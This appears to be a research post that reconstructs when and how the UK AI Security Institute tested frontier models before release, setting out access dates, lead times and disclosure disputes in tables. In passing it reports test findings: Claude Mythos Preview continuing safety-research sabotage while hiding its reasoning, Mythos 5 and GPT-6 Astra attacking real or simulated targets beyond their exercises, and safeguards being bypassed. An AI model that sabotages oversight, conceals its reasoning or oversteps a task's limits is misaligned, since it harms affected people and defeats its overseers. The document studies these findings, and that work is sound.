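|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Very likely, to a Gemini model | Two separate press reports and a company comment that fits them |
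| Anthropic | Very likely none for Claude 3; unknown for later models | Politico, with Jack Clark's remarks |
| OpenAI | Reportedly none by 19 April; unknown afterwards | Politico's unnamed sources |
| Meta | Reportedly none by 19 April; unknown afterwards | Politico's unnamed sources, with Clegg's remarks |

Neither AISI nor the developers published a date of access for any of these models, including Gemini, so their lead times cannot be calculated. The situation had improved by November 2024, when officials told MLex that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward for testing. The officials did not mention Meta.

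## Anthropic's models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude 3 without a test by AISI, but between June 2024 and November 2026 it gave AISI access to at least twelve models before release. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 count as one because they are the same model with different safeguards.) Figures for how long AISI had access before release have been published for only three of the twelve, all released between September 2025 and February 2026.

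### Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's statement that AISI tested "a near-final model" before deployment and shared its results with the American institute. The statement has no dates. Testing a near-final model is more reassuring than testing the "early" snapshots of later years, because AISI's findings probably held for the released model.

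The post's writer suspected that AISI had little more than an ordinary user's access. The writer argued that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access, and that its model card described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

The suspicion is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Companies don't always describe the access they give, and although Anthropic may not have shared its own techniques, AISI had been developing others.

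In October 2024 Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing its name. AISI and its American counterpart tested the upgraded model together before release. In June, AISI had tested the original alone and shared its results with the American institute. Their joint report, published in November, covers biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in February 2025. Chen lists about a week of work on it by METR but gives no figure for AISI. The list includes only testers with a published duration, so the missing figure is not evidence that AISI did not test the model.

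### Opus 4, and a model AISI did not test

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the two institutes jointly tested Opus 4 before deployment. They looked for potentially catastrophic abilities involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and autonomous action. The passage gives no dates and does not mention Sonnet 4. If the institutes had to choose between the models, Opus 4 was the right choice, because Anthropic had ruled out the need for stricter protections for Sonnet 4 but could not do so for Opus 4.

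Anthropic also promised both institutes a "minimally redacted" copy of its capabilities report, the internal assessment behind its decision on safeguards. This would let them compare their results with those of Anthropic, which had much more time with the model. According to the card, they "will also receive" the report, so they probably did not have it during their own tests.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, released that August, is unusual in stating that the company ran no new pre-deployment evaluations with external government partners. Anthropic's reasons were that the upgrade was incremental and the tests of Opus 4 were still relevant.

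Anthropic's policy required full safety tests only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them. A model met that standard if it had at least four times the effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods), or if six months of smaller improvements had built up. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. It solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4.

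That is a fair reason for skipping AISI once, but Anthropic decided for itself what counted as incremental, which the Bletchley statement left open. A developer could release a series of small upgrades without any government test by the same reasoning, although Anthropic's six-month rule limits how far Anthropic could do this.

The addendum also contradicts a claim made a year later, when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) called this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release evaluations, but AISI had also lacked pre-release access to Opus 4.1 and, earlier, Claude 3.

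### Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release in September 2025, and to Claude Opus 4.5 at least eleven days before its release that November.

In AISI's own report on Opus 4.5, Souly and colleagues say they based some of their test scenarios on what they had seen in "an earlier checkpoint" (snapshot), so AISI had at least two versions of the model. If the earlier one arrived before 13 November, the lead time was longer than eleven days. The team also ran one comparison on the released model instead of the snapshot because of "availability issues". AISI's access may have ended, or something may just have broken, but either would make it harder to recheck a result.

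Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Chen, citing the system card, reports that AISI had three working days. This is probably how long AISI had to test the model, because the figure appears beside a "one-week window" for CAISI. The list has no start date for AISI, so it is unknown how long before release AISI got access.

The other outside testers also had little time. Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the release, and a second two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken significant time. AISI may have received the model at about the same time, but no published date confirms this.

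### Mythos Preview and its unnamed testers

Anthropic never made Claude Mythos Preview generally available. On 7 April 2026 it gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the system card's sections on outside testing, Anthropic names METR, Epoch AI and Andon Labs but not AISI, and otherwise refers only to "government organizations" and "additional external partners".

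UK AISI was one of the unnamed testers in the card. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and its results match those in the card. In both documents, when testers started the model partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research, Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. Both also report that in 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, what it told the user did not match its private reasoning.

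The unnamed cyber testers were very probably AISI too. They used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI wrote a passage for a later system card that repeats, almost word for word, this card's description of the weaknesses built into the ranges. One result differs. Mythos Preview failed an industrial range in April, but AISI later reported that it had solved such a range in three out of ten attempts. A newer snapshot of the model or a larger computing budget could explain the change.

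It is less clear who ran the tests of AI research ability, which Anthropic describes as "severely time constrained". AISI may have run them too, but nothing in the card confirms this.

Anthropic did not publish when AISI got Mythos Preview, but it was probably no more than six weeks before the limited release. Anthropic's staff first got an early version for general internal use on 24 February, 42 days before that release, and AISI is unlikely to have had the model before most of them did.

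### Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

Opus 4.7 came out between 7 April and 28 May 2026. AISI reported running sabotage tests on a pre-release snapshot of the model, which is good evidence of early access, but its report has no dates. AISI ran the same tests on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without describing either as pre-release, so the study doesn't show whether it had early access to those two.

Claude Opus 4.8 was released on 28 May. Anthropic writes in its system card that it shared a pre-release snapshot with AISI for "open-ended testing, at their discretion", of behaviour related to misalignment. In the summary that follows, AISI calls the snapshot "an early checkpoint" and reports no spontaneous sabotage of safety research. AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs also ran Petri, an automated test that allows comparison with other companies' models. Neither passage says when AISI got access. The card's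 cyber chapter lists no tests by AISI, so AISI may have tested only for misalignment this time.

Twelve days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for everyone and has additional safeguards that block work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is only for vetted partners. In the contents of their system card, Anthropic lists four sections on AISI's work:

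- the model's cyber capabilities
- the strength of its safeguards
- its alignment
- how well people can monitor it by reading its reasoning.

This is the widest range of AISI tests in any of these cards. Anthropic published the card on the day of release, so AISI must have finished the work by then. Anthropic revised the card two days later but did not list the addition of AISI's results among the changes. AISI was probably still testing Opus 4.8 when it started on Mythos 5, since the two models were released only twelve days apart.

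Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July. According to two summaries that Anthropic reproduces in the card, AISI had "early checkpoints" for cyber tests and "a pre-release checkpoint" for misalignment tests, but neither gives a date for when access began. In the cyber tests, each attempt at a range could use 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI made ten attempts at the simulated corporate network, and Opus 5 completed eight. This testing took far more than a brief look at the model, but AISI could have run the attempts at the same time, so the figures can't be used to work out how many days it had access.

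In the misalignment tests, Opus 5 actively continued a sabotage attempt in 2 of 1,482 samples. AISI also repeated its tests on the released versions of four earlier models. The released Mythos Preview continued sabotage 1.7% of the time, compared with 7% for the pre-release snapshot. AISI had changed its methods between the two rounds of tests, so the lower rate doesn't establish that the final model was safer than the one AISI saw before release.

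### Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, two months after the reports about Mythos 5.1. The evidence that AISI had early access comes from its own *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This shows that AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before release, but not how early. The testing probably also covered the model behind Fable 5.2, because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model in both 5 and 5.1. AISI would still have needed separate access to Fable 5.2 to test the safeguards the public gets.

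### Mythos Preview is not Mythos 5

Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are different models that Anthropic released 63 days apart, but some press reports confuse them. Both went only to approved partners, and AISI tested both and found that they did about equally well on several of its cyber ranges. A reader who mistook AISI's tests of Mythos Preview for tests of Mythos 5 would conclude that AISI had Mythos 5 more than two months before release.

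Only Mythos 5 has a public version, Fable 5, which is the safest way to tell it apart from Mythos Preview. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported an incident involving Mythos 5. AISI had set the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its report eight weeks after the release of Mythos 5, so the incident is not evidence of early access.

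### The dates together

In the table, "not stated" means that the passage confirming AISI's access gives no date or duration. "Unconfirmed" means that AISI may or may not have had access. Readers can check the model's system card.

| Model | Release | AISI's first access | Time AISI had | Snapshot tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | not stated | not stated | "near-final" | *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (forum post) |
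| Upgraded 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | pre-release | the two institutes' joint report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | not stated | not stated | not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no mention | no mention | no mention | Anthropic, passage on outside assessments |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | no new test before release | none | none | Anthropic |
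| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | lead time of 7 days | "early" | Chen, matching the system card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | by 13 November 2025 | lead time of at least 11 days; tested for 8 | pre-release, at least two versions | Chen, matching the system card; Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | unconfirmed | 3 working days | unconfirmed | Chen |
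| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (limited) | not stated | not stated | two pre-release versions | Anthropic, without naming AISI; AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or May 2026 | not stated | not stated | pre-release | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | not stated | not stated | "early" | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5 limited) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | Anthropic |
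| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | not stated | not stated | "early" and "pre-release" | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 | 2026 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | pre-release (Mythos 5.2) | AISI, December 2026 |

### What AISI got besides the model

The clearest example of extra access is the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Souly and colleagues note that AISI had this for Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but not for OpenAI's GPT-5 in the same study. AISI had the full chain of thought again for Mythos Preview and Opus 5. Without it, AISI could not have found that Mythos Preview often reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless.

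AISI also tested Opus 5 without external safety classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and intervene when they become dangerous. In the public product, these can block a request or pass it to the older, weaker Opus 4.8, so leaving them on would sometimes have meant testing Opus 4.8 instead. For Mythos 5, Anthropic confirms that AISI worked without the cyber safeguards used on Fable 5, at least in the exercise that went wrong.

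In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers broader access, including systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It said the researchers had also worked with early safeguards and classifier data while looking for ways around them, and that it had changed its defences as a result. "Government researchers" could include American testers as well as AISI, so AISI may not have received everything listed.

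AISI's access was probably limited. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, for some of its own tests. AISI's summaries for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 don't mention receiving a helpful-only version or fine-tuning. Even with the classifiers off, Opus 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 11.1% of AISI's cases, so the model in those tests still had refusal behavior learned in training.

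AISI's choice of tests also changed. In 2024 and early 2025 it mainly tested dangerous capabilities and safeguards, in at least two cases jointly with the American institute. Starting with Sonnet 4.5, it regularly tested for misalignment. Anthropic writes in the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 that AISI tested at its own discretion, so Anthropic apparently did not set the tasks.

### Whether the time grew or shrank

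The time AISI had is known for three of the models. It had Sonnet 4.5 for five working days, including the write-up, then tested Opus 4.5 for six working days and Opus 4.6 for three. CAISI had a one-week window for each Opus model, so its time did not fall as AISI's did.

AISI's testing time fell as the gap between releases grew, from eight weeks between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to more than ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These three releases therefore don't suggest that a faster release schedule caused the drop. The figure for Opus 4.6 may cover only part of AISI's work, as the figure for Opus 4.5 covers only the misalignment tests.

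Releases did speed up afterwards. Between 7 April and 24 July 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, or about one release every three weeks. The date AISI first had access is not confirmed for any of them. AISI may have started earlier, tested several models at once, or had less time for each. The range of its tests on Mythos 5 and the scale of those on Opus 5 are some evidence that its testing time was not severely cut, but a larger staff and better automation could have produced the same results in fewer days.

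## OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Between September 2024 and September 2026, OpenAI gave AISI early access to at least five models: o1-preview, o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. AISI also attacked the safeguards on another product, ChatGPT agent. Neither OpenAI nor AISI appears to have published the date AISI first got access to any of them, so their lead times are not publicly known, unlike the seven days for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

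### GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1

No public source confirms that AISI had access to GPT-4o before OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, though Politico's April report does not rule it out. AISI later used GPT-4o as a comparison when it tested o1, but GPT-4o was publicly available by then, so this isn't evidence of early access.

The evidence is much better for o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the model launched on 12 September 2024, OpenAI said it had recently formalised agreements with the British and American institutes and had given both early access to "a research version" of the model. It did not say when the institutes got access, how far the research version differed from the released one, or what they tested. METR got the model nine days before the launch, but AISI could have started earlier or later.

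The announcement also slightly supports Politico's report in the dispute of early 2024. If OpenAI had only "recently" formalised its agreement with AISI by September, the two sides probably had no finished agreement in April.

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, and the two institutes published the results of their joint pre-deployment test the same month. They tested the model's abilities in cyber attacks, biology, and software and AI development. Unlike their joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this one did not cover safeguards. They found o1 roughly as capable as the models they compared it with, except that it solved some cryptography challenges that none of the others could. OpenAI confirmed in one sentence of its o1 system card that the institutes had tested "a version" of the model, but did not include their results.

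AISI had access to the research version of o1-preview at least 84 days before OpenAI released o1, but this does not count as early access to o1, which was a later model.

### The report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its own staff and outside testers for safety tests from months to days. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, some testers had less than a week to test o3, the reasoning model OpenAI released on 16 April. OpenAI replied that testing took less time because it had made the process more efficient, partly through automation.

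The article did not name AISI among the testers who had lost time. AISI may have been one of them, since it is an outside tester and had tested OpenAI's previous reasoning models. But OpenAI had never published how long AISI had to test those models, so a cut can't be measured. It is also unconfirmed whether AISI had access to o3 before release.

The claim is easier to check for other testers. Chen's list shows that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and 15 days with o3 and o4-mini. The drop is large, but these figures may exaggerate it, because the GPT-4 figure runs from the start of recruitment and OpenAI did not say how long any individual expert had the model. METR's 15 days are consistent with the Financial Times's "less than a week", which applied only to some testers.

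After that, the times stopped falling steadily. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. The two organisations ran different tests, so their figures are poor evidence of a trend and no evidence about AISI's access.

### Safeguards on their own schedule

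Capability tests measure what a model can do, ideally with its protections off. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past those protections, which include the model's trained refusals and external classifiers. A developer can build and share the classifiers before the model is finished, so the two kinds of test don't have to start at the same time.

In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that in May AISI had begun attacking its safeguards against biological misuse. The work covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and GPT-5. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. AISI therefore started work on the safeguards 47 to 77 days before the release of ChatGPT agent and 68 to 98 days before the release of GPT-5, depending on when in May it began.

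Those are the longest periods for AISI's work on any OpenAI product, but they don't show how long before release AISI had each product. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July, so AISI was quite possibly working with older models in May. OpenAI also didn't say when AISI first had access to ChatGPT agent itself.

According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, both institutes had early access to the model and tested its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, as well as its safeguards. The card separately describes AISI's longer-term work on safeguards, for which OpenAI supplied prototypes, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the monitoring models' written reasoning. AISI found several ways to bypass the model's own refusals and one way to bypass every layer of protection, which OpenAI said it was fixing.

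This access was deeper than a customer gets, but it was uneven. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, though it did not have GPT-5's full chain of thought in the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found it to be the second model, after Claude Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated cyber attacks from start to finish. The article also mentions assessments of safeguards. None of this establishes when AISI got the model. SecureBio had it before release, which makes early access for AISI plausible but does not confirm it.

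OpenAI writes in its system card for the GPT-5.6 family that it gave AISI "early access to GPT-5.6 Sol" for an independent, pre-deployment evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI does not say the same of Terra or Luna, the two smaller models in the family.

Sol solved 95% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 85%, with overlapping margins of error. The difference was larger on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Sol did not complete an attack on a second, better-defended network, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated.

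"Pre-deployment" is ambiguous here because GPT-5.6 had two releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company released a preview to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the US government's request. General release followed on 9 July. AISI had Sol more than 13 days before general release if it got access before the preview, and at most 13 days before if it got access during the preview. In the second case, OpenAI's partners may have had the model first.

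### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, AISI and the Cabinet Office have all confirmed that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026. This is the best-documented case of early access to an OpenAI model, although the date access began is still undocumented.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, has two sections on AISI's work, one on alignment and one on monitorability, or how easy the model is to monitor. OpenAI revised the card several times that month but did not list adding AISI's results among the changes, so AISI had almost certainly delivered them by 3 September.

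For the alignment tests, AISI gave Astra hard hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 samples where the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to win developers' trust. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, it did so in 2 of 500 samples. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI did not know how much that affected its behaviour. AISI also repeated its tests for sabotage of safety research and found no sabotage.

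AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published 25 days after the model's release, confirms that the institute ran these tests before the release. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, so the tests examined what the model attempts when nothing stops it. They don't show whether the classifiers would have worked.

The card mentions testing time only for the monitorability tests. OpenAI says that AISI had "a limited amount of testing time" and that this limited the depth of its analysis. AISI could not complete its agentic tests, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools. It therefore measured abilities that would help a model evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra could evade it. For example, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a skilled person about 31 minutes, compared with under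 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI evidently had access to Astra's raw reasoning, because it judged how readable that reasoning was. The summaries available to ordinary users worked less well, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber tasks. This matters because AISI intended to rely on such summaries in its cyber evaluations.

The only indication of the dates came from the Cabinet Office. After the news that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, a spokesperson told Kelly that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before public release "only last week". The government had a reason to mention a success at that point, but OpenAI's card supports the claim.

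The release was on Thursday 3 September. If the spokesperson spoke that week, "last week" meant 24 to 30 August. If the spokesperson spoke the following week, it meant the week of the release, and the testing before release fell between 31 August and 3 September. Taken literally, the remark therefore puts at least some of AISI's testing in the ten days before release. It doesn't establish when AISI started, so the lead time could have been shorter or longer than ten days.

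OpenAI was more precise about Apollo Research's access in the same card. Apollo tested Astra for three days, with high-volume access and visible reasoning for two of them. It thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing time was so short. AISI may have had longer, but "limited" could mean three days or three weeks.

The card also reports no AISI tests of cyber capability or safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability, but the outside cyber tests in the card come from Irregular, a private security lab. For safeguards, OpenAI reports tests by SecureBio and four private companies. AISI may have done more testing than the card includes, or it may have spent its time on alignment and monitorability.

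OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card when it released them on 22 September. The new sections on alignment and monitorability contain no AISI results, so AISI's access to both models is unconfirmed.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, and AISI published results for it on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

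AISI does not say there whether it got GPT-6.2 Astra before or after release. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), does not specify the timing either, but it confirms that AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot disable those safeguards, so OpenAI must have given AISI special access, which it could have done before or after release.

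Some facts suggest that the access came late. AISI said in September that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before public release, but it made no such claim about GPT-6.2 Astra in December. The White House had also made its request to developers in September, between the two releases. If OpenAI released the model early in November, AISI also had time to do the work after the launch. However, AISI had received the previous Astra in advance, and it often leaves timing out of its reports. The Zero Energy results shouldn't count as evidence of pre-deployment access unless OpenAI or AISI confirms the timing.

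### The dates together

The table's two testing columns include only work that OpenAI or AISI has described as taking place before release, or work that began before release.

| Model | Release | AISI access before release | Dates for AISI's work | Capabilities and behaviour tested | Safeguards tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | unconfirmed | none | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
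| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | yes, "a research version" | none | not stated | not stated |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | yes | none | cyber, biology, software and AI development | not in the joint test |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | unconfirmed | none | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | yes, for work on safeguards | safeguards work from May 2025 | unconfirmed | biological misuse |
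| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | yes | safeguards work from May 2025 | cyber, biological and chemical | yes, including biological misuse |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | unconfirmed | none | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (limited); 9 July 2026 | yes, but unclear before which release | none | cyber | unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | yes | "last week", early September 2026 | alignment and monitorability | none reported |
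| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | unconfirmed | none | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |

OpenAI publishes dates and durations for other testers. Chen's list has eight entries for OpenAI's models, and at least some of the timing in six of them comes from OpenAI's own system cards. None of the eight entries gives a figure for AISI. The GPT-6 Astra card also lists three days for Apollo but gives no figure for AISI.

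AISI gives no more detail in its own reports on OpenAI's models. It reported that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but not for how long. Its summaries for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 included dates. Those for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did not, so AISI may have stopped including dates in 2026. Confidentiality terms with OpenAI could also explain why the dates are missing for its models.

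Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI and the British government can tell whether AISI's testing time shrank between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, or whether the cuts reported in April 2025 affected it. Outsiders also cannot check whether AISI failed to finish its tests of GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI handed the model over late or because AISI had planned more work than it could do.

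## Google DeepMind's models, from the first Gemini to Gemini 4

In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only one of four leading developers to have shared a model with AISI before release. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a commitment. Google has since confirmed that AISI had early access to Gemini 3 Pro, but has not said how early.

### Gemini Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro

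The model that AISI had early in 2024 was almost certainly Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini family, which Google announced in December 2023 and released on 8 February 2024. According to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of the Financial Times's report, AISI had begun testing existing models and had access to unreleased ones "like Gemini Ultra". This doesn't establish that AISI tested Ultra, but Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute*, the progress report of 5 February, that AISI had started pre-deployment tests on models from leading companies, and Ultra is the only unreleased model named in the press reports.

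The Financial Times had published its report by 7 February, so AISI had access to Ultra at least one day before release, or at least three days before if Hogarth was referring to Ultra. The actual lead time could easily have been weeks.

Google's later account is less specific. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that Google DeepMind had worked with AISI since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". That is consistent with early access to Ultra, but also with tests after release.

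Google has not published the terms of AISI's access to Ultra. It let some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, but this left the model's trained refusals in place. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first models, also describes tests of Gemini Advanced, the chatbot version, by 50 "power users" and a group of security specialists. These tests were closer to ordinary product testing.

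For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Chen quotes Google as saying it gave outside groups a February 2024 snapshot "for a number of weeks". Google opened the model to a limited group of developers and business customers on 15 February. Testers could therefore have had a February snapshot for at most two weeks before this limited release, and some of their time with it probably came afterwards. Whether AISI was one of these outside groups is unconfirmed.

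### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card (Google's term for a system card). Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) argued that this broke Google's July 2023 White House pledge to publish a safety report with every major release that advanced the state of the art.

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch there was no model card because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model went into full production. Fortune then asked Google whether AISI had been involved. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Google did not answer and said only that it had tested the model internally before release.

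The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. It was eight pages long, with a short section on safety and no mention of outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document, which described significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. According to PauseAI, Google's later reports, up to June, did not name them either.

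On 29 August, five months after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release on 25 March, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company's models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google said it had also shared the model with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But TIME established that AISI had received the model only after its release. The spokesperson's statement was true, but on its own it could easily have been taken to mean that AISI tested the model before release.

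Google did not say how long after 25 March it shared the model. AISI could have had it the next day or in June.

### The lawmakers' letter

TIME was reporting on an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, which PauseAI's British branch published the same day. Nolan (2025) reported 60 signatories in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. The letter's page now lists 63, including MPs, peers and members of the devolved parliaments and assemblies. Among them are the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron.

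PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. It demands that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outside parties testing each model, with "the exact timelines of their testing procedures".

The letter's signatories mainly complained that Google would not say whether AISI had taken part. They did not allege that AISI had received the model late, so TIME's finding was worse for Google than their complaint.

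Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. OpenAI had also published late. According to TIME, it took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February, as long as Google took to publish its first card. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that other companies appeared to have broken their promises too, and that the campaign had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

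### Whether an experimental launch counts

There is a reasonable case for experimental releases. As Doshi described them, Google releases a model in a limited way, collects feedback and improves it before the production launch. The March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been limited if only a few hundred approved users had tried it at first.

Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro free of charge from 25 March 2025, according to PauseAI, and within days Google had rolled it out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The model's release date was therefore 25 March, whatever Google called it, and AISI had no lead time.

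Google's later wording is also hard to reconcile with the defence. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes carrying out a risk assessment for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first external deployment was surely in March. The passage dates from November and concerns Google's internal tests, so it can't show that Google broke its own rules in the spring. It does suggest that Google no longer treats production as the start of deployment.

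It is harder to judge whether Google met the Seoul commitments, because they are so loosely worded. Google said it had assessed the risks before release, and the commitments did not require it to use outside testers or involve the British government. Google therefore probably did not breach them by releasing the model without first giving it to AISI, though this clearly fell short of what Sunak had announced at Bletchley.

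The charge about disclosure is stronger. Google promised in Seoul to explain how governments take part in testing, but it did not answer when a journalist asked about AISI. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. The exception for commercial secrets does little to excuse Google's silence, because Google named AISI in August anyway. Five months is a long time to leave such a simple question open, even if the promise sets no deadline, and Google eventually answered through a magazine instead of a safety report.

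Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the launch to a car manufacturer asking the public to report when the brakes don't work. This is a little unfair because Google had run its own checks, though no outside inspector had examined the model before the launch.

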